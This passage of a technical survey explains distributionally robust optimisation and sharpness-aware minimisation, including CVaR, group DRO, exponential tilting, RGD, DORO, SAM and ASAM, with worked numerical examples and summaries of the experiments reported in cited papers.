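Under both measures, a distribution that includes anything outside the training set is infinitely far away, so the adversary can only reweight existing examples.

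Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, caps each example's share at $1/(\alpha n)$. The adversary maximises the weighted loss by giving this maximum share to the examples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide. The adversary chooses each group's share of the data distribution, and examples within a group count equally. The expected loss is then the average of the group losses weighted by these shares, so the adversary maximises it by putting the whole distribution on the group with the highest loss. Algorithms usually shift the shares towards that group gradually. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (Holland and Hamada, 2024) describes an update that multiplies each group's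 share by the exponential of its loss times a rate, then rescales the shares. If two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, a rate of 0.1 raises the worse group's share from 50% to 52.5% in one step and, if the losses stay the same, to 73% after ten.

Datasets often have no group labels, and *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the other uncertainty sets can be used without them. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, CVaR at $\alpha$ is at least as high as the worst group's loss, and the worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius at least $1/\alpha-1$ is at least as high as that CVaR. (The paper uses $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is larger than necessary when $\alpha$ is below one half.) A KL ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ also contains the distribution of every such group. A low value of any of these objectives therefore guarantees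 a low loss on every group of at least that size, even if the groups are unknown.

The table applies this to the four examples with $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The known groups are the first two examples and the last two, and the fourth example is the hard one.

| Uncertainty set | Share of the hard example | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 25% | 0.60 |
| Known groups | 50% | 1.10 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 50% | 1.10 |
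| Chi-squared ball, $r=1$ | 68% | 1.47 |
| KL ball, $r=\log 2\approx0.69$ | 81% | 1.72 |

The chi-squared and KL balls contain the uniform distribution over every half of the data, but they also contain many other distributions, some of which put more weight on a single example. Their guarantees are therefore looser.

A Wasserstein ball also lets the adversary move the examples. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of moving a grain depends on its start and end points. The ball contains every distribution that the adversary can reach with a fixed amount of work, including distributions with inputs that are not in the training set.

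This makes a difference when a model fits every training example exactly. In the two-weight model from earlier, no reweighting can raise the loss at the exact fits (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5). If the adversary may instead move each input by a distance of up to 0.14, the worst loss becomes 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. This loss is proportional to the squared length of the weights, so this form of DRO acts much like an ordinary penalty on large weights. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties can be interpreted this way. A penalty with such an interpretation can still be wrong for a given problem, and in this model it favours an exact fit that is not the best one.

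### From a KL ball to exponential weights

Reweighting is the kind of DRO that RGD uses, and the KL ball leads to a simple formula for the shares. To find the worst shares in the ball, charge the adversary a price $\beta>0$ for each unit of divergence. It then maximises

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\beta\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)-r\Big)$$

over shares that add up to 1. A high price keeps the shares close to equal. The right price is the one at which the adversary uses up exactly the radius $r$.

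1. At the maximum, moving a little share from one example to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $q_i$ is the same number $c$ for every example: $\ell_i-\beta\log(nq_i)-\beta=c$.
2. Solving for $q_i$ shows that it is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. With $\gamma=1/\beta$, and after rescaling so that the shares add up to 1,

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\gamma\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\ell_j}}.$$

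3. Putting these shares back into the adversary's objective cancels the separate losses and leaves

$$\frac1\gamma\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\gamma\ell_i}\Big)+\frac r\gamma.$$

4. The smallest value of this expression over all $\gamma>0$ equals the highest expected loss in the ball.

The weighting in step 2 is called exponential tilting, and $\gamma$ is the tilt. For the four examples with $\gamma=1$, the exponentials are 1.105 for each easy example and 8.166 for the hard one. The hard example's share is 8.166 / (3 × 1.105 + 8.166), or about 71%, and the expected loss under these shares is 1.52. Their KL divergence from equal shares is 0.47, so they are the worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.47. The expression in step 3 gives the same expected loss, 1.05 + 0.47 = 1.52.

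The gradient of the expression with respect to the model's weights is $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$. Training with a KL ball is therefore gradient descent that gives harder examples larger shares $q_i$ and recomputes the shares at every step.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, drop the term $r/\gamma$ and use the rest as a training objective, tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM). As $\gamma$ goes from 0 to infinity, TERM moves smoothly from the average loss to the largest loss. In the example, it rises from 0.6 near $\gamma=0$ to 1.05 at $\gamma=1$ and approaches 2.1. They also allow negative tilts, which give hard examples less weight. With $\gamma=-1$, the hard example gets 4% of the weight. A negative tilt amounts to replacing the adversary with a helper who picks the most favourable nearby distribution.

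### A fixed tilt or a fixed radius

For a constant $\gamma$, the term $r/\gamma$ is also constant, so TERM solves a penalised problem, in which the adversary may choose any shares but its objective is reduced by $1/\gamma$ for each unit of divergence. A ball of radius $r$ instead limits the divergence to at most $r$. At any one setting of the model's weights, some $\gamma$ makes the two problems agree, but that $\gamma$ depends on the losses, which change during training.

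If the hard example's loss falls from 2.1 to 1.1 and $\gamma$ stays at 1, its share falls from 71% to 48%. Keeping the radius at 0.47 requires the share to stay at 71%. The shares depend on $\gamma$ times the gap between the losses, and the gap has halved, so $\gamma$ has to rise to 2. As the losses even out, a fixed $\gamma$ weights the examples more equally, whereas a fixed radius keeps weighting the worst examples heavily even when their losses are only slightly higher than the others.

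Kumar and colleagues state that DRO with a KL ball equals tilting with a constant $\gamma$ that does not depend on the weights. Their proof minimises over the weights and the Lagrange multiplier of the KL constraint together, then takes $\gamma$ from the optimal multiplier. This is correct at the solution, but $\gamma$ is not known until the problem is solved. Fixing $\gamma$ in advance means accepting whatever radius it implies.

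The penalised form does have a practical advantage when gradients are estimated from random batches. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the variance of these estimates falls in inverse proportion to the batch size for CVaR and for a chi-squared penalty. The bound doesn't extend to a chi-squared ball with a fixed radius, because for every batch size there are cases where the variance is at least of the order of the radius.

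### A small radius penalises the variance of the losses

The right size for $r$ depends on what DRO is for. One use is to lower the population loss on data from the original source. By standard bounds, the population loss is, with high probability, at most the training loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$ and a smaller term, where $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the loss across examples. ERM minimises the training loss and ignores the variance. Adding the variance term to the objective can create many local minima, even when the loss is convex. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) shows that a small chi-squared ball has nearly the same effect and keeps the problem convex.

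The derivation is short. Write each share as $q_i=1/n+u_i$. The $u_i$ add up to zero, so the adversary raises the training loss $L$ by $\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-L)$. The ball limits $\sum_i u_i^2$ to $r/n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise is at most $\sqrt{r/n}$ times $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, and it reaches this limit when each $u_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i-L$. The highest expected loss is therefore

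$$L(w)+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

provided that no share becomes negative. With $r=c/n$ for some constant $c$, the second term has the same form as the one in the bound. In the example the variance is 0.75, and $r=1$ gives 0.6 + 0.87 = 1.47, as in the table. The formula stays exact there up to $r=3$, when the easy examples reach a share of zero.

Suppose that, on 100 training examples, model A has a mean loss of 0.50 with standard deviation 1, and model B has a mean loss of 0.52 with standard deviation 0.2. ERM selects A. With $c=1$, the robust objective is 0.60 for A and 0.54 for B, so DRO selects B, whose training loss is a more reliable estimate of its population loss.

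Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the excess loss of the robust solution shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, while ERM's shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. They also note that in classical estimation problems with a correctly specified model, ERM is already asymptotically optimal and the robust solution adds a bias. Other divergences, including KL, lead to the same kind of variance term when the radius is small.

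It is doubtful how much of this carries over to large neural networks. At interpolation, every training loss is close to zero, so their variance is too, and the penalty vanishes at every exact fit. A network that has memorised random labels has as little variance in its training losses as one that has learned the true labels. If reweighting helps such networks, it must do so earlier in training, by affecting which exact fit they reach.

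### A large radius protects the tail

Duchi and Namkoong turned to radii that do not shrink with $n$ in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018). They aim for good performance on almost all inputs, including those from groups that nobody has labelled. Their example is speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with minority accents. If the test distribution lies inside the ball, the robust objective is an upper bound on the model's expected loss under that distribution. Minimising this objective is equivalent to controlling the upper tail of the losses, meaning the losses on the model's hardest inputs.

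The two uses need very different radii. A chi-squared ball needs a radius of 9 to cover every group that makes up 10% of the data, however large the training set is. Variance regularisation uses a radius of 0.001 with $c=1$ and 1,000 examples. In the four-example case, that radius raises the share of the hard example from 25% to about 26%.

With a large radius, DRO emphasises rare, difficult examples. Holland and Hamada warn that this usually means suppressing or ignoring most of the training data, which seriously harms test performance. They contrast DRO with the tradition of robust statistics, which treats difficult examples as anomalies and reduces their influence.

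### Outliers

An example may have a high loss because it comes from a rare group or because its label is wrong. DRO gives it more weight in both cases.

Zhai and colleagues showed the damage on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using 5,049 training examples and a small neural network. They compared ERM with CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst of four overlapping groups by race and sex, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The DRO losses fell steadily throughout, so the optimisation was working. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049, DRO was accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set hardly affected ERM but made both DRO methods inaccurate and unstable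 again.

The removal step is weak evidence by itself, because it must also have removed some examples that were difficult but correct. *Contextures* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, acknowledges that not all the removed examples were outliers. The flipped labels are better evidence because they are certainly wrong.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of portraits. Accuracy on the worst group was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with the DORO version of CVaR. DORO also made training steadier than CVaR alone, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0, although ERM's was only 0.7. However, Zhai and colleagues chose the final models using group labels in the validation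 data, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. This weakens the case for a method meant to work when the groups are unknown.

DORO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare case either. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$ it would discard the hard example among the four, leaving no hard example to protect. On CelebA the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.005, and worst-group accuracy fell at larger values. The method works if the outliers have higher losses than the rare groups, which there is no general reason to expect.

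*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes two checks for any method that handles both distribution shift and outliers. The method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning if the uncertainty set permits no shift, and to ordinary DRO if the data contain no outliers. DORO's objective satisfies both checks because separate parameters control the two kinds of protection. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives plain DRO, and setting $\alpha=1$ gives ERM on the data that remain after trimming.

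### RGD, line by line

RGD uses one number, the cap $\tau$, to control both the emphasis on hard examples and the protection against outliers. One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of $B$ examples.
2. Compute the loss $\ell_i$ of each example at the current weights.
3. Compute a multiplier for each example, $g_i=e^{\gamma\min(\ell_i,\,\tau)}$, with $\gamma=1/(\tau+1)$.
4. Multiply each example's gradient by its multiplier and average: $v=\frac1B\sum_i g_i\nabla\ell_i$.
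5. Update the weights: $w\leftarrow w-\eta v$.

The software treats the multipliers in step 4 as constants when differentiating. If the problem restricts the weights to some region, step 5 also moves them back into that region.

Without the cap, this is SGD on the average of $e^{\gamma\ell_i}$, apart from a constant factor. The tilted objective is $1/\gamma$ times the logarithm of that average. Kumar and colleagues leave out the logarithm, which doesn't change where the minimum is, because the logarithm always increases with its argument. The average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the training set, but taking the logarithm of both introduces bias. Some earlier methods dealt with this bias by keeping moving averages of the example weights or computing gradients twice. A step of RGD takes no more computation than a step of SGD.

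With $\tau=1$, the tilt is 0.5. If the four examples form a batch, each easy one has a multiplier of 1.05. The hard one has a loss of 2.1, which is capped at 1, so its multiplier is 1.65 and its share of the total weight is about 34%. Without the cap, its multiplier would be 2.86 and its share 48%. The cap limits the extra weight the hard example receives without removing the example or shrinking its gradient.

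The multipliers do not add up to a fixed total, so they affect the step size. Their average in this batch is 1.20, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate by 20%. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' advice to use a somewhat lower learning rate than for the baseline.

Raising $\tau$ raises the cap but weakens the tilt. With $\tau=9$ the cap no longer affects the hard example, but $\gamma$ is only 0.1 and the share falls to 29%. No example can count more than $e\approx2.72$ times as much as another in the same batch, so RGD reweights more mildly than CVaR or a large ball. It also fails the check for zero shift, because setting $\tau=0$ turns off the tilt and leaves plain ERM, with no protection against outliers.

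Since each multiplier depends only on the example's own loss, RGD is also ordinary training with a different loss function. The new loss grows exponentially with the old one up to $\tau$, and linearly after that. Holland and Hamada similarly describe tilting and CVaR as transformations of individual losses. If RGD improves a classifier, the reason may be robustness to changes in the data, or that the transformed loss suits the task better.

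The theory behind RGD covers little of its use in practice. Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncapped version gets within order $(\log T)/\sqrt T$ of the minimum after $T$ steps if the losses are convex and bounded, which they are not for neural networks. They motivate the method by variance regularisation, but its tilt $\gamma$ is far too strong for that. For a KL ball of small radius $r$, the worst-case distribution has $\gamma\approx\sqrt{2r/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. With $r=1/n$, a variance of 1 and ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images, $\gamma$ would be about 0.001, and RGD uses 0.5. This is closer to the regime that protects against high losses in the tail, where the theory bounds the loss after a distribution shift but does not guarantee any improvement on the original distribution.

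Other divergences give other multipliers, such as $\ell+\tau$ for chi-squared and $1/(\tau-\ell)$ for the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. The latter upweights high-loss examples more aggressively. Kumar and colleagues found that the exponential version worked best overall. They say current theory does not explain why, and suggest choosing the divergence by cross-validation.

### What RGD's tests found

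Kumar and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNet. They compared RGD with ERM and two uncapped tilting methods, TERM and ABSGD, the second of which keeps a moving average of the example weights.

| | ERM | TERM | ABSGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 78.44 ± 0.35 | 78.03 ± 0.27 | 77.12 ± 0.82 | 79.11 ± 0.12 |

RGD's gain over ERM in this table is 0.67 points, but it is 1.01 points in the paper's summary and 0.9 points in another of its tables (78.1 for the baseline and 79.0 for RGD). The smallest of these gains is about twice the reported spread of the ERM runs, so RGD probably does improve accuracy, but by an uncertain amount. On DeiT-S, a similar network with a higher baseline, accuracy went from 80.05% to 80.13% with untuned RGD.

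The uncapped methods did no better than ERM, despite extensive tuning. When Kumar and colleagues removed the cap from RGD, its best accuracy was about 1 point lower. On ImageNet, then, tilting improved accuracy only when it was capped.

A second experiment tested the cap directly by flipping the labels of some CIFAR images at random. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Labels flipped | ERM | TERM | RGD |
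|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.89 ± 0.32 | 92.90 ± 0.09 | 93.04 ± 0.24 |
| 20% | 76.83 ± 2.30 | 58.70 ± 39.76 | 90.69 ± 0.24 |
| 40% | 70.77 ± 2.31 | 73.17 ± 31.59 | 88.90 ± 0.15 |

The pattern on CIFAR-100 was similar. With 40% of the labels flipped, ERM reached 43.01%, TERM 46.59 ± 22.80% and RGD 57.17%. TERM's spreads are so wide that its averages mean little, and they suggest that some runs collapsed while others did well. Such instability is to be expected of uncapped DRO, given the results of Zhai and colleagues.

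RGD's 18-point lead over ERM is much harder to explain. ERM weights all images equally, whereas RGD gives a mislabelled image up to 1.65 times the weight of one that the network already fits if $\tau=1$, and more if $\tau$ is higher. The cap explains why wrong labels harm RGD less than TERM, but nothing in the derivation explains why RGD should resist them better than ERM. Kumar and colleagues tuned RGD's learning rate, which affects how quickly a network memorises wrong labels, so the tuning may account for part of the difference. The result needs independent replication before it can count as evidence for the DRO explanation.

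The gains on language tasks were mixed. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and report results on seven tasks of the GLUE benchmark. The average score was 82.05 with RGD and 80.11 without, and RGD was better on six of the seven. When they pre-trained BERT from scratch, RGD raised its accuracy at guessing hidden words from 71.31% to 71.35% in the table, although the text gives the gain as 0.2 points. In a six-layer model of the GPT type, RGD lowered the log-perplexity, the average loss per token on held-out text, from 2.922 to 2.898. They also report gains on unseen domains and rare classes, and a small gain from adding RGD to SAM.

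### Uses in language models

DRO suits language models because their users differ so much from one another and from the people who supplied the training data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses where someone preferred one to the other. The DPO loss for a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is a scale factor times how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than a fixed reference model does. The robust version minimises the highest expected DPO loss over preference distributions near the observed one. This is meant to guard against differences in preferences between populations, languages, regions or periods.

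Suppose that three pairs have a margin of 2 and one has a margin of −2, giving losses of 0.13 and 2.13 respectively. The gap is 2, as in the four examples above, so a tilt of 1 again gives the last pair 71% of the weight. That pair may come from a community whose preferences are missing from the rest of the data, or from an annotator who clicked on the wrong response. Preference data contain both kinds of pair, so outliers are at least as serious a problem here as in image classification.

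Group DRO avoids part of this difficulty, because a single bad example only counts as one member of its group. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses group DRO to reduce bias and groups training sentences by their content, such as gendered language or religious terms. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses group DRO to train reasoning models. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) works on individual tokens in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

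DRO can also work without changing the model's weights. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, uses it to search for prompts. An automatic search normally keeps the prompt with the best average score on one set of test questions, but such prompts often fail when the questions change. Li's method instead looks for the prompt with the best worst-case score over all distributions in a ball around the distribution of the questions. Li tested it on rewriting text in a formal style, debugging code and translation, with the same number of queries for each method.

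## How the two notions differ

For a small radius, each method's objective is roughly the training loss plus a penalty. SAM's penalty, derived earlier, is $\rho$ times the length of the loss gradient. The penalty for DRO with a small chi-squared ball is $\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. Near equal shares, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared one, so a KL ball of radius $r$ acts like a chi-squared ball of radius $2r$. With SAM on the left and KL DRO on the right, the two objectives are therefore approximately

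$$L(w)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert \qquad\qquad L(w)+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

Lam (2013) derived the second formula in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* to measure how far off a simulation's result could be if its assumed input distribution was slightly wrong. The theorem also gives the next term, $\tfrac{r}{3}\,\kappa_3/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation of the losses from their mean. This term is positive when a few losses lie far above the rest. For the four examples used earlier, both $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ and $\kappa_3$ are 0.75. With $r=0.01$, the variance penalty adds 0.122 to the training loss of 0.600, and the next term adds 0.003. The total, 0.726, agrees with the exact worst case to three decimals.

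At a larger radius, the formula with only the variance penalty can rank models wrongly. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on each of four examples, and model B has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 0. B is never worse than A, but with $r=0.5$ the formula gives 1.18 for B and 1 for A, because variance also counts losses that are below average. The exact DRO objective is 1 for both, since no weighted average can exceed the largest loss. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the same point about investment portfolios, where the robust objective penalises only the downside risk.

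### What each penalty responds to

The table gives both penalties for a model with one weight $w$, which predicts $w$ for every example and has loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. The penalties are computed at $w=0$ for four small training sets.

| Labels | Losses | Gradients | SAM's penalty | KL DRO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 | $\rho$ | 0 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 1, 1 | 0 | $\sqrt r$ |
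| 2, 0 | 2, 0 | −2, 0 | $\rho$ | $\sqrt{2r}$ |
| 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

SAM's penalty depends only on the average gradient. In the second row the gradients cancel, so the penalty is zero even though one example's loss is four times the other's. KL DRO's penalty depends only on how unequal the losses are. In the first row the losses are equal, so the penalty is zero even though a small change in the weight would raise both. Neither penalty reflects the conflict in the last row, where lowering either example's loss raises the other's. 1-SAM's penalty does, because it perturbs the weight separately for each example.

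The two radii are not comparable either, because $r$ does not depend on the weights. There is no general way to convert one into the other, so it is meaningless to say that the two methods give the same amount of robustness.

### When every training loss is zero

As the two-weight model showed, reweighting cannot raise the loss of a model that fits every training example exactly. A DRO method that only reweights examples therefore cannot favour one exact fit over another. Lam's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the losses are not all equal, because reweighting examples with equal losses does not change the expected loss.

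SAM's first-order penalty also vanishes, but its curvature term remains and can differ between exact fits. This term is the same at every exact fit of the two-weight model in the first section, but it varies if each weight is a product of two factors, $w_1=a_1b_1$ and $w_2=a_2b_2$, which makes the model a small two-layer network. When the two factors of each weight have equal size, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at an exact fit is $10(|w_1|+|w_2|)$.

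The exact fits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) had population losses of 0, 0.31 and 2.81. Their largest eigenvalues are now 10, 10 and 20. With $\rho=0.1$, the SAM objective is about 0.05 at the first two and 0.10 at the third, whereas the DRO objective is zero at all three. SAM correctly ranks the third fit worst, but it does not separate the correct fit, (1, 0), from (0.5, 0.5).

Reweighting could still help if it led training to a different exact fit. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. Their theorems cover any method that, at every step, gives each example a share of the total weight and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Most DRO methods work this way, as does importance weighting, which uses fixed weights, usually larger for rarer groups.

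In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient of one example's loss is its input multiplied by the model's error on it, so every step moves the weights by a combination of the training inputs. Changing the shares changes the combination but not the set of points that training can reach. If the inputs are linearly independent, that set contains only one exact fit, so every method that brings the training loss to zero ends there. In the two-weight model, each gradient likewise points along (1, 1), so from (0, 0) any reweighting leads to (0.5, 0.5).

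The other results are weaker, or need more conditions.

| Model and loss | Where reweighting ends | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | The same weights as ERM from the same start | Linearly independent inputs; training loss goes to zero |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Nearly the same outputs as ERM, with a gap that shrinks like (width)$^{-1/4}$ | Shares settle at positive values; small learning rate; long training |
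| Linear, logistic loss | The same direction of the weights as ERM | Linearly independent inputs; shares settle at positive values; small learning rate |
| Very wide network with a weak penalty on weight changes, squared loss | Outputs within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of unpenalised ERM | Training loss ends below $\varepsilon$; small learning rate |

RGD meets the condition on the shares because, once the losses are near zero, all its multipliers are close to 1 and it becomes ordinary SGD. CVaR can fail the condition because it gives the easiest examples no weight. For a linear model with squared loss, this failure makes no difference, provided the training loss still goes to zero.

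Zhai and colleagues illustrate the linear result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same weights. The example does not show whether large networks behave the same way.

Classifiers need a separate argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, which measure how far the outputs lie on the correct side. For a large margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $q$ gives $e^{-(m-\log q)}$, the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by $\log q$. A weight of 100 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 4.6, which is a large change when margins are about 5 but negligible when they have grown to 1,000. In the limit, a linear classifier's weight vector points in the direction that makes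 the smallest margin as large as possible, whatever the values of $q$. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had earlier analysed this effect.

The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss falls like $1/m$ instead, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, and this effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses with such polynomial tails and shows that they restore the influence of example weights on the final model, even when it is overparameterised.

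### Reweighting early in training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in experiments before there was a theory for it. Importance weighting had a strong effect early in training. They tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and after enough epochs most of them gave models that they could not distinguish from unweighted ones. A penalty on large model weights restored part of the effect, but dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, did not.

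Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early effect of re-weighting. They trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two large classes apart by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

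They then analyse a simplified network in which training learns each distinction in a time inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. If the large classes are $R$ times the size of the small ones, distinctions among the large classes are $\sqrt R$ times as strong as those among the small ones, so with $R=10$ training learns them about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size makes the learning times equal. Training reaches the same final state with or without the weights.

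A toy experiment by Kumar and colleagues fits this account. In a linear regression with ten features, five features appeared in 50 examples each and the other five in only one each. RGD estimated the rare coefficients much faster than SGD. The labels contained no noise and every feature appeared at least once, so only one exact fit existed, and SGD would also have reached it given enough steps. RGD's advantage was speed, which helps if training stops early.

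Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume long training without early stopping. The results for wide networks also assume that the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights, which ordinary networks often do not. When a network departs from that approximation, reweighting could lead to a different exact fit, but the DRO objective gives no reason to expect a better one.

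### When rescaling leaves the function unchanged

A network that multiplies its input first by $a$ and then by $b$ has the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ when trained on one example with input 1 and label 1. With $(a, b)$ set to either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the network returns its input unchanged, so both settings have the same loss on every example and the same DRO objective for any uncertainty set.

SAM treats the exact fits (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) very differently. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at an exact fit is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. The highest loss within a distance of $\rho=0.1$ is about 0.01 for the first point and 0.50 for the second, where a change of 0.1 can reduce $b$ to zero.

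Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation. Their argument concerns networks of rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a layer by a positive $\alpha$, and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$, leaves the function unchanged. They prove that rescaling any minimum with some curvature in this way can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once.

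Dinh and colleagues also show how to make the highest loss within the radius large. They shrink one layer until the norm of its weights equals the radius, and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A perturbation of that size can then set the small layer's weights to zero, so that the network gives the same output for every input. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum fails in the opposite way, because it makes every minimum of a network with one hidden layer infinitely flat.

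The objection shows that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one, but not that flat minima generalise badly, and in the example no rescaling brings the eigenvalue below 2. The objection also means that SAM may reduce sharpness without changing the model's predictions. In the earlier valley example, SAM roughly halved the curvature by drifting from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1). If the model there predicts $xy$ times its input, that drift leaves every prediction unchanged. Some of the large drops in curvature measured in real networks could also come from rescaling of this kind.

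### Scaling the radius with the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, respond by changing the shape of the region that SAM searches. Their method, adaptive SAM, divides each weight's perturbation by the size of that weight before measuring the length:

$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,|w_2|,\dots).$$

A weight of 10 can thus move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. Approximating the loss as linear gives the perturbation $\rho\,T_w^2\nabla L/\lVert T_w\nabla L\rVert$, which takes no more computation than SAM's.

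With $\rho=0.1$, the worst perturbation raises both weights by about 7% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and the highest nearby loss is 0.011 at each point. Kwon and colleagues prove that the highest nearby loss stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. For convolutional networks, they also give a version that scales a whole filter at a time. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) confirm that Dinh and colleagues' criticism does not apply to adaptive sharpness, and that the invariance extends to the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers.

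In practice the invariance is only approximate, because the software adds a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for stability. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026), which uses ASAM to train networks while removing most of their weights, sets this constant to 0.01. In the example, that value raises the highest nearby loss to 0.0109 at (1, 1) and 0.0119 at (10, 0.1), a negligible difference compared with SAM's.

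Kwon and colleagues also tested whether adaptive sharpness follows generalisation more closely than ordinary sharpness. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight penalties and dropout rates, then compared the ranking by sharpness with the ranking by the gap between population and training loss. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 no relation, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Adaptive sharpness did slightly worse than ordinary sharpness when only the dropout rate varied. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that even adaptive sharpness does not correlate well with generalisation in larger, more modern models, as discussed in a later section.

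A sharpness measure can be invariant to rescaling the weights and still rank solutions wrongly. In the two-layer version of the two-weight model, the largest eigenvalue in ASAM's rescaled coordinates is $10(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. This is 10 at the correct fit (1, 0), 5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 25 at (−0.5, 1.5), so ASAM favours (0.5, 0.5) over the correct fit.

ASAM also remains sensitive to the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a constant larger than 1 lowers the logistic loss and eventually the adaptive sharpness, without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after normalising the outputs. The DRO objective is sensitive to this scaling too, because it depends on the losses.

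When DRO only reweights examples, its objective depends on the model's weights solely through the training losses. The objective is therefore the same for any two weight settings with the same losses, whether they compute the same function everywhere or only on the training data. This is why DRO is unaffected by rescalings that preserve the function and cannot rank exact fits. SAM distinguishes settings in both situations. ASAM distinguishes between different functions that fit the data but ignores rescalings of the same function, which is closer to what a measure of generalisation should do.

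### When a small group competes with the majority

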